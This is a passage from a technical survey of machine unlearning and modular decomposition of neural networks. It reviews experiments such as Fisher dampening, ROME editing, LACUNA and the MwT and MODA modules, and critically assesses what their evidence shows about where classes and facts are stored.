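| rocket (of 100 classes), vision transformer | 94.7%, 0% | 88.9%, 88.9% | 90.1% |
| mushroom (of 100 classes), ResNet18 | 80.1%, 0% | 76.3%, 75.6% | 72.9% |
| one person's face (of 105), ResNet18 | 97.8%, 0% | 98.5%, 98.4% | 100% |

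Making ResNet18 forget the class "rocket" changed only 1.7 percent of its weights and took two minutes, compared with 30 minutes for retraining. The changed weights were clearly necessary for the answer "rocket", and removing random weights could hardly have hurt one class so much and the rest so little. It is a little less certain that the weights are specific to rockets in ResNet18, since the average loss of 1.7 points on the other classes could be concentrated in a few that resemble rockets.

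Accuracy on forgotten pictures shouldn't always fall to zero. Foster and colleagues also had networks forget part of a class, such as pictures of the sea within a broader class of natural scenes. A network retrained without any sea pictures still put 91 percent of such pictures in the right broad class, because it had learned from similar scenes. After dampening, the figure was 75 percent, so dampening removed too much compared with retraining.

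Foster and colleagues point out that the method comes with no guarantee, and that repeated removal requests will eventually degrade the network because nothing repairs it. Fisher information can also miss redundant parts. In the saturated version of the four-unit network, it would be zero on cat images for every weight behind h2 and h3, so the rule would not change any of them.

### What stays behind in the earlier layers

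By 2026, dampening had become a standard baseline. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) lists it among the established methods, and *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) reports that a newer method was more selective than dampening when a small network had to forget cats and dogs. The main criticism in recent work is that a network can stop giving an answer while keeping nearly everything it needs to produce it.

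In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) compared unlearned networks with ten retrained ones on CIFAR-10. Dampening reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0 and kept 97.4 percent on the others. They also compared activations just before the last layer, using a similarity measure that is 1 for a perfect match and doesn't depend on the order of the units. On images of the forgotten class, the retrained networks had an average similarity of 0.80 to one another. The original network's similarity to them was 0.58, and dampening raised it only to 0.60.

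Next they fine-tuned the networks on five images of the forgotten class and measured how many epochs it took for accuracy on that class to reach 90 percent. All three dampened networks reached it, in 25 to 35 epochs. Seven of the ten retrained networks reached it, in 44 to 48 epochs, and by then they had lost far more accuracy on the other classes than the dampened networks had. Three runs are not many, but the ranges don't overlap, so the dampened networks probably kept something that helped them relearn the class.

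*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports that several unlearning methods mainly changed the weights of the final classifier, while the layers below still represented the forgotten classes. A new classifier trained on those layers could recognize the classes again. The effect of many methods is therefore close to that of simply deleting an output unit.

Choosing the weights more carefully may not help. SalUn (saliency unlearning), a widely used method, computes the gradient of the error on the forget set and selects the weights with the largest gradients. It then trains only those weights to give the forgotten images random wrong labels, while keeping the other answers correct. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) repeated this training with different choices of weights and kept everything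 else the same. They then averaged the internal features of five images of the forgotten class and checked how many other images of the class they could recognize by closeness to that average.

| Weights that could change (CIFAR-10) | Images of the forgotten class recognized from features |
|---|---|
| half, with the largest gradients (SalUn) | 93.2% |
| half, with the highest Fisher information | 93.4% |
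| half, at random | 93.9% |
| all | 93.6% |
| none: network retrained without the class | 41.5% |
| none: untrained network | 25.5% |

All four edited versions scored 0 percent on the forgotten class by the usual measure. On CIFAR-100, this measure couldn't distinguish even the retrained network from the edited ones, but a more precise test also found no difference between the ways of choosing weights.

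The selected weights were hardly specific to a class. Selections for two different classes had a Jaccard overlap of 0.397, and the overlap between a class's selection and one computed from the retain set was almost the same, at 0.395. Two random halves of the weights would overlap by 0.333. Habbati and colleagues attribute this to the last layers, which held about 92 percent of the squared gradient before any selection, so every version of the training changed roughly the same part of the network. When they froze the last layers and forced the changes into earlier ones, the network still stopped giving the answer, but a simple classifier could still separate the class.

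This evidence is inconclusive for dampening. The selection by Fisher information used only importance on the forget set, whereas dampening divides that importance by overall importance, which should cancel much of what the classes share. Dampening also changed 1.7 percent of the weights rather than half.

Recovering a class from a network's features doesn't prove that a copy was left behind, either. The retrained network in the table had never seen the class, yet its features still allowed 41.5 percent recognition. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (2026) also recovered dogs from a network retrained without them. A network that can tell cats from horses has learned about fur, legs and ears, which also help to recognize dogs. Evidence of a leftover copy has to come from comparing the edited network with a retrained one.

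In the four-unit network, removing h2 and h3 to delete the cat class would leave the unused cat detector h1 in place. Anyone with a few pictures of cats could then connect h1 to a new output.

### Causal tracing and rank-one edits

A fact in a language model has no output unit of its own. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced a method of looking for facts, causal tracing, which is a form of activation patching. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

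1. Run the model normally. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the words "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Keep the noise, but restore the original activations at one word and a few neighboring layers.
4. Measure how much of the probability returns. If it rises to 0.462, those activations restore half of what the noise removed.

On average, the largest effects were in the early and middle MLP layers. Meng and colleagues therefore changed facts there, with a method called ROME (rank-one model editing). It treats a weight matrix W as a memory that turns a key k, the activation pattern for a subject, into a value. The simplest way to make the matrix give a new value v for that key is

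W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ/(kᵀk).

The added piece has rank one, like the pieces in parameter decomposition. In the two-by-two layer from that section, W = [2, 1; 1, 2] turns the cat input (1, 1) into (3, 3). Changing the target output to (0, 0) gives a correction of −[1.5, 1.5; 1.5, 1.5], which removes exactly piece A. The response to dogs doesn't change, because the dog input is at right angles to the cat input. Keys in a real model are rarely at right angles to each other, so ROME also uses statistics from many other subjects to limit side effects.

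ROME worked well, but this is weak evidence that causal tracing had found where facts are stored. Hase and colleagues tested 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Tracing placed many of them in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that Meng and colleagues had edited. Edits at layer 6 also worked no better for facts that tracing placed near that layer. The correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was slightly negative there (−0.13) and close to zero in most other layers.

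They also measured how much of the variation in editing success each factor could explain. For ROME, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8. But this comparison is limited, because ROME achieved over 96 percent of the possible improvement in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain.

Other versions of the test left more variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues tried erasing facts, strengthening them and forcing the right answer from a noisy prompt, using ROME, a variant that spreads the change over several layers, and two kinds of fine-tuning. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most with the noisy prompts, the task most like tracing itself,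 but even there, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

Their suggested explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Information accumulates from layer to layer, so an edit to one layer can override what another contributes. This is enough to change an answer, but the overridden fact is still in the weights, which is a problem for anyone who needs it removed.

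### Editing the wrong weights on purpose

Developers of unlearning methods have nonetheless kept trying to find the right weights first. *SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) scored MLP units with nearly the same calculation that Dai and colleagues used for knowledge neurons, then changed only the high-scoring units and the attention layers. It compared this with changing all the MLP units on TOFU, a collection of questions about invented authors. In LLaMA2-7B, the restriction raised correct answers from 72 to 78 percent on the retain set, but also from 10 to 20 percent on the forget set. In OLMo-1B, it improved forgetting and slightly hurt retention. On a second benchmark, it improved both. These results don't show that the method selected the right units, because changing fewer units might preserve a model's other knowledge whichever units they are.

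Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, compared three published methods for selecting 10 percent of a model's value vectors with random selection. A value vector is the set of outgoing weights of one MLP unit, where many researchers think the MLP stores its content. In both models tested, unlearning worked better with a random 10 percent than with any of the three selections.

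Perhaps the three methods had simply looked in the wrong place. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew the right place:

1. Fine-tune a model on the retain set, using all its weights.
2. Pick a random 10 percent of the value vectors, and train the model on the forget set while changing only those.
3. Unlearn the forget set by changing only the same value vectors, or by changing only another random 10 percent.

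Each attempt's score reflects how well it traded forgetting against retention over the whole course of unlearning. It is based on how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest, and higher scores are better. The rows are four training objectives for unlearning.

| Objective | LLaMA3.1-8B, storage weights | LLaMA3.1-8B, other weights | OLMo2-7B, storage weights | OLMo2-7B, other weights |
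|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Knowing the true location made no visible difference. With five random seeds, a small advantage could have gone unnoticed, but the differences had no consistent direction. Lee and colleagues also trained the model to match the output of every MLP layer in a reference model that had never seen the forget set. Training the other weights worked about as well as training the storage weights. They conclude that the set of weights that must change for unlearning is not strictly determined.

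This is strong evidence that the model's behavior changed, but it doesn't show that the data was removed. When only the other weights could change, the weights that stored the forget set kept exactly the same values. The model stopped giving the answers because changes elsewhere counteracted those weights. Undoing the changes would bring every answer back, so by any reasonable definition the model still contains the data.

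In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) worked out which words each vector of weights promotes in two language models, and collected hundreds of vectors that each stand for a concrete concept. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect while the model was running. Ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to attacks designed to extract it.

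The two studies seem to disagree about whether location matters because they tested different things. Lee and colleagues showed that changing weights that don't store an answer can make a model withhold it. Hong and colleagues showed that some concepts depend on identifiable vectors, and that removing these vectors does more than suppress the concepts. Their collection includes only concepts for which they found a clear vector, so it can't show how many concepts lack one.

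### LACUNA

We can only judge whether an unlearning method changes the right weights if we know which weights store the data. Using an attribution method to find them would be circular, because the result would only show whether two methods agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this by choosing which weights would store the data before training language models on it. The models had 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and the data consisted of profiles of 1,200 invented people, including email addresses, cities of birth, phone numbers and driver's license numbers.

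They divided the profiles into six groups and gave each group its own 5 percent of the weights, chosen individually at random from all but a few layers. During further training, text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text could change all the weights. A later section explains this kind of gradient masking. With only 1 or 2 percent of the weights per group, the models did not memorize enough. Performance on general tests stayed about the same.

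For each type of data, they selected 200 people whose details the model had memorized, half to forget and half to keep. The forget set belonged to three of the groups, and so to 15 percent of the eligible weights. They then tried four unlearning methods:

- AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, edits a few early and middle layers in a way that should leave other known facts unaffected.
- MemFlex uses gradients to find parts of the model where the forget set and the retain set pull in different directions, and changes only those.
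- SimNPO trains the whole model to make the unwanted answers less likely, with less pressure on answers it has already forgotten.
- The oracle is allowed to see which weights hold the forget set. It changes only those, with a simple objective that raises the error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set.

Boglioni and colleagues measured localization precision by scoring each weight by how much the method changed it. They then calculated the AUC, the probability that a random weight inside the forget set's mask has a higher score than a random weight outside it. Suppose two weights inside the mask changed by 5 and 2, and two outside changed by 3 and 1. The inside weight changed more in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Changing weights without regard to the mask gives 0.5. They tried several ways of scoring the changes, including whether a change reversed what the weight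 had learned, and reported the one most favorable to each method.

The table shows the results for email addresses, with the 1-billion-weight model first in each cell. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Method | Share of the answer's tokens still right | Change in MMLU score (points) | Localization precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2%, 37.1% | +0.1, +0.2 | 0.500, 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8%, 1.6% | −1.5, −1.5 | 0.500, 0.500 |
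| SimNPO | 17.7%, 9.8% | −1.8, −28.8 | 0.515, 0.512 |
| Oracle | 1.6%, 1.6% | −1.2, −1.5 | 0.915, 0.911 |

None of the three real methods changed the storage weights noticeably more than other weights. Even SimNPO's small lead wasn't specific to the data it was supposed to remove, because its precision in the smaller model rose slightly, to 0.519, when weights holding the retain set also counted as correct. Precision was almost identical for the other types of data. Yet MemFlex suppressed email addresses in the larger model as thoroughly as the oracle did, even though its precision was exactly at chance. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' conclusion that a method can stop a model from giving an answer without locating the weights that store it.

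To test whether the data would come back, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model to answer questions about a separate set of invented people. They then asked about each of the 100 people in the forget set 200 times, and counted a leak if the right answer appeared even once. After AlphaEdit or MemFlex, a large share of the email addresses resurfaced. SimNPO leaked fewer, and the oracle leaked the fewest. The researchers conclude that precise unlearning is linked to real erasure, and that the other methods mostly hide the data.

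The evidence for that conclusion has several gaps, although the conclusion may still be right. The oracle's precision is high by construction because it can change only the weights inside the mask. Adding random noise to those weights would also score highly. So 0.915 is a reference point for other methods, but it doesn't show that the oracle erased anything.

The link between precision and resurfacing also depends on the type of data. For phone numbers and driver's license numbers, SimNPO resisted the fine-tuning as well as the oracle did, despite a precision of only 0.51 to 0.52. In the larger model, MemFlex leaked no phone numbers. Boglioni and colleagues treat this as an isolated exception. The oracle did clearly better on email addresses, which are easier to guess because many contain the person's name. Some of the leaked addresses may therefore be correct guesses, and testing a model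 that had never seen them would show how many.

The oracle also used a different training objective from the other methods, so its success may not be due to which weights it changed. The experiment lacked a control that applied the same objective to a random 15 percent of the weights. Lee and colleagues ran that kind of control and found no advantage for the true location, but they didn't test whether the data resurfaced. Combining the control with a test for resurfacing would show whether changing the right weights makes forgetting last.

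Finally, the storage is artificial, because training normally lets every example change every weight. Nothing suggests that ordinary training would scatter one person's details over a random 5 percent of the weights. Natural storage could be more concentrated and easier to find, or it could be spread over many weights that other facts also depend on. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories may not be very localized in ordinary models, and suggest that developers confine sensitive data to chosen weights from the start.

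### The claims a deletion needs

As the first section explained, the deleted weights must be necessary and specific, and the network must hold no second copy of the class or fact. Necessity is the easiest to test, as long as the test covers different ways of phrasing the question. A test of specificity should focus on the classes or facts most similar to the target. For example, a test of deleting the rocket class should check missiles and airplanes before unrelated classes such as mushrooms.

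Nobody can check every place where a large model might store a second copy of a deleted class or fact. A practical substitute is to try to recover it, by fine-tuning or by training a new classifier on the model's features, and compare the result with a model that was never trained on the data. Some recovery is normal for a class, because a network trained without images of dogs can quickly learn to recognize them using features it learned from other animals. But a model that was never trained on a particular driver's license number has almost no chance of producing it, so if the number reappears, the deletion failed.

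How much a second copy matters depends on what access people have to the model. If they can only send it questions, suppressing the answer may be enough, and which weights are changed seems to matter little. If they can download the weights and train them further, they may be able to recover a hidden copy.

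## Cutting out and reusing one module per class

Reusing a class is less demanding than deleting it, because it doesn't matter if the network also encodes the class elsewhere. Someone with a ten-class network who only needs to recognize cats and dogs could cut out a module for each and join the two into a smaller classifier, ideally without any training.

Developers could also replace a faulty module with a better one from another network. Pan and Rajan (2021), in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, give the example of Google Photos, which once labeled a Black woman as a gorilla. Google responded by suppressing the label, which left the faulty network unchanged. Pan and Rajan suggest, among other fixes, replacing its gorilla module with one from a network that doesn't make this mistake.

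### Recording which units are active

Pan and Rajan first cut networks into modules in 2020, but only networks made of fully connected layers, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Their 2021 method also handles convolutional layers. It makes a module for one class as follows:

1. Run training images of the class through the network. Remove every unit that is inactive on all of them, together with its incoming and outgoing weights.
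2. Run an equal number of images from the other classes, and bring back units that are active on these.
3. Replace the network's outputs with two, one for the class and one for everything else. The weights into the second output are the average of the weights into all the other classes' outputs.
4. Work backward from the outputs and remove units that contribute only to "everything else".

Without step 2, a module would assign every image to the class it was built for. In the four-unit network, only h4 is active on dogs, so the dog module would consist of h4 alone and label every image "dog". Adding cat images restores h1, h2 and h3, but this makes the dog module the whole network. The cat module is also the whole network, because all four units are active on cats. Selecting units by activity also keeps h1, even though it has no effect on any answer.

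In a convolutional layer, removing weights for one position in the image would remove them for every position. Pan and Rajan therefore switch off the positions that are inactive for the class and leave the weights in place.

They tested this on nine combinations of network and images. Classifying each image by a vote among the modules was on average 1.8 percentage points less accurate than using the original network, and 6.7 points less accurate in the worst case. The average Jaccard overlap between a module and the whole network was 0.63. Because a module is part of the network, this means that modules kept 63 percent of the network on average. Any two modules of that size must share at least 26 percent of the network.

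Pairs of modules from the same network did 2.5 points better than a new network trained on the two classes, but pairs from networks trained on different image datasets did 7.6 points worse. The second result is understandable, since a module for the digit 2 from a network of digits was not trained to reject the letter F.

### Learning a mask

Another approach freezes the network's weights and trains a mask that selects some of them. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2021) used such masks to study how networks divide up their functions. Gradient training can't adjust a mask of zeros and ones directly, because it works by making small changes. The usual solution is to train ordinary numbers and round them:

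1. Give each unit or weight a trainable number λ, and convert it to a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(λ) = 1/(1 + e^(−λ)).
2. Round this value to 0 or 1, and multiply the unit's output or the weight by the result. When computing gradients, act as if the rounding had changed nothing.
3. Adjust the λs to minimize the classification error plus a sparsity penalty, such as a constant times the sum of all the σ(λ).
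4. After training, keep the parts whose value rounds to 1.

A λ of 2 gives 0.88, which rounds to 1, and a λ of −2 gives 0.12, which rounds to 0. In the four-unit network, the penalty would lower the λ of h1 until the mask dropped it, because removing h1 doesn't increase the error. The mask could also drop either h2 or h3.

Kingetsu, Kobayashi and Suzuki (2021), in *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition*, set the size of each module in advance instead of using a penalty. They train a score for every weight and keep only the weights with the highest scores, such as the top 10 percent. They also add a small trainable layer that turns the network's outputs for all the classes into a yes or no for one class.

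### Four measures

Researchers mostly judge modules by four numbers:

- Module accuracy is how well a single module separates its class from the others.
- Accuracy after recombination is how well several modules classify images together.
- Module size is the share of the network's weights, units or filters that a module keeps.
- Overlap is how much two modules have in common, usually measured as Jaccard overlap.

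A module's accuracy is only informative if the test includes other classes. Kingetsu and colleagues cut a handwritten-digit network into ten modules, each with 10 percent of the weights. They tested every module on ten tasks, in each of which half the images showed one digit and half showed the others. The modules scored between 92 and 99.6 percent on their own digits and 44 to 47 percent on the other tasks.

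A good module should get those low scores. On another digit's task, a module that accepts only its own digit wrongly rejects every image of the other digit, which is half of the total. It also wrongly accepts the images of its own digit, which make up a ninth of the remaining half. That leaves 44.4 percent correct.

### The method determines the overlap

Kingetsu and colleagues could change the overlap between two modules through the training objective, so the overlap doesn't by itself measure how much the network shares between two classes. They wanted modules to have many weights in common, because joining them then gives a smaller network, so they added a term that penalizes a module's scores for differing from the average over all modules.

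In the digit network, each module had 10 percent of the weights. Two modules together covered 17.5 percent of the weights without this term and 12.2 percent with it, so they shared 2.5 percent of the network's weights without the term and 7.8 percent with it. Their Jaccard overlap was 0.14 without the term and 0.64 with it, compared with 0.05 for two random sets of that size. Mild versions of the term left the average accuracy of single modules at 99 percent. The strong version, which produced these overlap figures, could reduce accuracy on color photographs.

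In the four-unit network, a module can combine h4 with either h2 or h3, so the overlap between the cat and dog modules can be 1/3 or 1 for the same network. The overlap reflects only which of the network's many possible modules the method chose.

### Training with mask generators

Modules cut from ordinary networks tend to be large. *Modularizing while Training* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports that the group's earlier method, CNNSplitter, kept 57 percent of a network's filters in each module. The paper therefore proposes training the network to be modular from the start, an approach called MwT.

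In MwT, each convolutional layer has a mask generator, a small extra layer that produces a separate mask for every image. It gives each filter a value from 0 to just under 1, and the network multiplies the filter's output by this value. Training minimizes

classification error + α × (1 − similarity within classes) + β × similarity between classes,

where similarity is the average cosine similarity of two images' masks. If two cat images both have the mask (1, 1, 0) and a dog image has (0, 1, 1), the similarity is 1 within the cat class and 0.5 between cats and dogs. Both extra terms matter. When Qi and colleagues left out the one for similarity within classes, images of the same class began to use different filters, which makes modules larger. After training, a class's module consists of the filters with a value above zero on more than 90 percent of the class's images.

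In a comparison on four small networks, MwT's modules kept 15 percent of the filters on average, and their Jaccard overlap was 0.22, compared with 0.58 for CNNSplitter. MwT's accuracy was 91.5 percent, against 92.7 percent for ordinary networks and 89.8 percent for CNNSplitter. But MwT's accuracy was measured on the complete network with its mask generators still attached, while CNNSplitter's was measured on its recombined modules. To reuse MwT's modules, Qi and colleagues add a new output layer and fine-tune the joined modules for about five epochs on images of the chosen classes.

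### Recombining modules without fine-tuning

*DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (Ngo, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) tested modules without that last step. It joined them into classifiers for many subsets of the classes and averaged the accuracy. The table shows the results for VGG16. MODA is the paper's own method. GradSplitter and INCITE cut up networks trained in the ordinary way. The last column is calculated from the average size and overlap of the modules.

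| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Module size, CIFAR-10 | Jaccard overlap, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary network, not cut up | 95.2% | 78.2% | – | – |
| MODA | 94.5% | 78.2% | 2.7% | 0.35 |
| GradSplitter | 94.7% | 47.3% | 58.7% | 0.89 |
| INCITE | 73.8% | 39.0% | 52.0% | 0.96 |
| MwT without fine-tuning | 47.9% | 6.8% | 52.2% | 0.94 |

MwT's modules lost over 40 points of accuracy when used without fine-tuning. MwT is meant to include fine-tuning, so this loss doesn't show that it fails in practice, but it does make the accuracy of a fine-tuned classifier weak evidence about the modules inside it. Not all earlier methods lose this much. GradSplitter's modules worked almost perfectly on CIFAR-10, though not on CIFAR-100.

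MODA has no mask generators. It acts on the units' activations during training, with three extra terms in the objective:

- Affinity rewards similar activations for images of the same class.
- Dispersion rewards different activations for images of different classes.
- Compactness penalizes the total activation, which pushes weakly active units to zero.

A class's module includes every unit that is active on at least 90 percent of the class's training images. Across 15 combinations of network and images, MODA's training lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on average before any cutting, and took a third longer than ordinary training. The compactness term made the modules about 18 percent smaller and also lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points.

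Ngo and colleagues report that MODA's modules have up to 24 times fewer weights than those of MwT, its closest competitor, and overlap up to 37 times less. Much of the difference in size comes from the fully connected layers, which hold over half of this VGG16's weights and which MwT doesn't divide among the classes.

Ngo and colleagues use an unusual definition of overlap. They divide the number of weights two modules share by the number of weights in the whole network, so small modules always have a small overlap. Two identical modules, each containing 2.7 percent of the network's weights, would have an overlap of only 2.7 percent. MODA's modules for CIFAR-10 are this size and have an overlap of 1.4 percent, so about half of each module's weights are also in the other. Their Jaccard overlap is 1.4/(2.7 + 2.7 − 1.4) = 0.35. By this measure, MwT's overlap is less than three times MODA's.

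With larger images and more classes, the modules hardly separate at all. The table compares CIFAR-10 with 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes.

| Network and images | Accuracy after recombination | Module size | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 94.5% | 2.7% | 0.35 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 88.0% | 8.8% | 0.78 |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 8.9% | 0.33 |
| MobileNet, ImageNet | 89.0% | 84.3% | 0.90 |
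| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 8.1% | 0.51 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 89.4% | 98.2% | 0.98 |

A ResNet18 module for one ImageNet class is practically the whole network, so its good accuracy isn't surprising. VGG16's modules are small, but modules for different classes share most of their weights, so MODA has mainly found weights there that no class needs, as ordinary pruning does.

The modules differ mainly in the later layers. In VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, two modules share more than 99 percent of the weights in each of the first three convolutional layers, but less than 0.15 percent in the last three. This agrees with the ablation studies, which found class-specific units mostly near the end of a network.

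Ngo and colleagues also took weak networks that recognized a certain class poorly and substituted the output of a module from a stronger network. Scores from two networks aren't on the same scale, so the researchers added a small calibration layer and trained it for a few epochs. Accuracy rose by an average of 12 points on that class and 3.5 points on the others. The calibration layer can also correct errors, so some of the gain may not come from the new module.

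### Modular transformers

*NeMo* (Bi, Qi and colleagues, 2025) extended MwT to vision transformers. It masks single units, of which the networks in the study have 41,472, because attention heads would be too large as building blocks. A typical vision transformer has only 96 heads in 12 layers, so ten modules that shared no heads would get about ten each, less than one per layer.

With so many units, simply adding up the separate terms of MwT's objective worked poorly. NeMo combines them in a single term,

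−ln(A/(A + B)),

where A is the average of e^(s/0.2) over the classes, with s the similarity of masks within a class, and B is the same for pairs of classes. If the similarity is 0.9 within every class and 0.5 between classes, the term is 0.127. Reducing the similarity between classes to 0.1 lowers it to 0.018.

On average, a module kept 11.6 percent of the units, and the Jaccard overlap between two modules was 0.14. The modular networks were 87.0 percent accurate, compared with 88.3 percent after ordinary training, and the largest loss in accuracy was 3.6 points. Bi and colleagues also tried an adapted version of MwT on four combinations of network and images. On those four, the adapted MwT kept 26 percent of the units and reached 80 percent accuracy, while NeMo kept 11 percent and reached 85 percent.

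Joined modules for two classes used 14 percent of the original weights and were 96.6 percent accurate. As with MwT, this accuracy was measured after adding a new output layer and fine-tuning, so it is unclear how well the modules would work without these changes. The original transformers were also weak, with only 77 to 78 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Testing agreement near decision boundaries

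Accuracy after recombination can look good even if the modules get many difficult inputs wrong. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, therefore test modules on the inputs closest to a decision boundary, where a tiny change would alter the network's answer. They call a network decompositional if someone can cut it into modules that meet three conditions:

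- Agreement: on inputs near a boundary, the recombined modules give a different answer from the original network at most 10 percent of the time.
- Low overlap: no two modules have a Jaccard overlap above 0.5.
- Real reduction: every module lacks at least 30 percent of the original units.

Measuring the distance to a boundary is impractical, so the test uses the margin, which is the highest class score minus the second highest. Scores of 5.0, 4.8 and 1.0 give a margin of 0.2. The test covers the 20 percent of inputs with the smallest margins. If the modules disagreed with the network on 21 percent of these inputs and on no others, they would disagree on only about 4 percent of all inputs, which is easy to overlook.

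The method extracts modules by learning masks over whole units, keeping the weights frozen and removing half of the units. The training data include artificial examples close to a decision boundary. To make one, the method alters an input until the network's prediction changes, then repeatedly halves the distance between the original and altered inputs.

The language model is a small version of BERT. DBPedia contains texts in 14 classes, and AG News contains news in four. Wanda is the pruning score based on weights and activations, and mutual information pruning ranks units by how much information their activations carry about the class.

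| Network and data | Method | Disagreement near boundaries | Largest overlap | Meets all three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, DBPedia | learned masks | 0.052 | 0.363 | yes |
| BERT, AG News | learned masks | 0.213 | 0.395 | no |
| BERT, DBPedia | learned masks, starting from weight magnitude | 0.127 | 0.922 | no |
| BERT, DBPedia | Wanda, single weights | 0.010 | 0.994 | no |
| BERT, DBPedia | Wanda, whole units | 0.380 | 0.989 | no |
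| BERT, DBPedia | mutual information, whole units | 0.349 | 0.867 | no |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | learned masks | too high | low enough | no |
| DeiT vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | learned masks | too high | low enough | no |

For the vision models, the study reports only whether they met each condition. For the two BERT results with ordinary learned masks, it uses Hoeffding's inequality to add an allowance for the limited number of test texts. This raises the disagreement to 0.064 on DBPedia and 0.247 on AG News. The allowance doesn't cover the possibility that a small margin is a poor guide to the distance from a boundary.

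Pruning single weights with Wanda preserved the predictions best, but only by giving every class nearly the same weights. The 14 modules are in effect copies of one pruned network, which agreement alone would not reveal. The overlap condition is a sensible way to rule this out. GradSplitter's results show the same pattern in a vision model, with accurate modules and an overlap of 0.89.

However, an overlap of 0.363 doesn't show that the successful modules are made of class-specific units. Each module keeps half of the units, and two random halves have an expected overlap of 0.333. Random masks would therefore easily meet the conditions on overlap and reduction, so only the condition on agreement is demanding. A comparison with random masks would have shown how much the choice of units matters for agreement, but the comparison methods don't include them.

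The initial mask values also had a large effect on overlap. The largest overlap was 0.363 when every unit started with the same value, but 0.922 when units with large weights started with higher values. The trained network and the classes were the same in both cases, which supports the conclusion from Kingetsu and colleagues' experiments that overlap depends heavily on the method.

Even in the successful case, the modules varied in quality. The median module for DBPedia disagreed with the original network on 7 percent of the difficult texts, but the worst disagreed on 51 percent. The network as a whole still met the agreement condition because the other modules can compensate for a bad one when they are used together. Someone who reuses the bad module separately loses that compensation.

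Lee, Seong and colleagues conclude that decompositionality "emerges in NLP Transformers but fails in CNNs and ViTs", which are vision models. They suggest that BERT keeps the information about each class in separate places, while vision models spread it over many units that several classes share. But they tested language models on only two datasets, both with the same small type of model, and decomposition succeeded on only one. On the other, AG News, all four modules failed, with disagreements between 0.18 and 0.31.

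The evidence on vision comes from a single dataset, CIFAR-10. DBPedia may be unusually easy. The researchers suggest that AG News is harder than DBPedia because each of its few classes is broader, but acknowledge that the two datasets also differ in other ways.

### Why a working module may not be where the network computed the class

Learning a mask is a form of training even though it changes no weights, because choosing which weights to keep can create an ability that the network didn't have. Kingetsu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers started with random weights, trained only a mask, and obtained accurate classifiers. No weight in those networks encoded any class before the researchers chose the mask. This can work because there are so many possible masks. A network with only 300 weights has 2^300 of them, or about 10^90.

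A mask can produce a module from parts that the network didn't use. Suppose we change the four-unit network so that h1, the unused cat detector, feeds into the cat score through two connections with weights of 1 and −1. They cancel, so h1 has no effect. A mask could cut the connection with the weight of −1 and remove h2 and h3. The cat score then equals h1, and the dog score is still 0.5 times h4. The masked network classifies every image correctly, but the original network recognized cats entirely through h2 and h3.

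Extra trainable layers and fine-tuning make this more likely, because they can produce an answer from information that the network didn't use. Recording activity doesn't create new abilities, but it can pick up unused units such as h1. The modules of a network made modular by training show where that network encodes its classes, but not where an ordinary network would.

An ablation can show whether the original network relied on a module. In the example, removing h1 from the complete network changes no answers, which shows that the module is a new construction that the original network did not rely on. Another check is to learn a mask of the same size on a copy of the network with random weights. If that module works nearly as well, the original module's success is little evidence that training stored the class in those weights.

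## Training a network so that the location is known

All the methods described so far search a trained network in which nobody planned where anything would go. A developer can instead choose the weights for a topic before training and delete them later if necessary. MODA and NeMo train networks so that their classes separate, but the developer doesn't choose which units each class gets.

### Gradient routing

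Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to make this choice. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Set aside a region of the network for the topic, such as a few extra units in some layers.
2. Label the training examples, or the single words, that belong to the topic.
3. Run every example through the whole network and compute the gradients as usual.
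4. On labeled examples, multiply the gradients by a mask that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, so that only the region learns from them. Let the other examples change all the weights.
5. After training, set the region's weights to zero.

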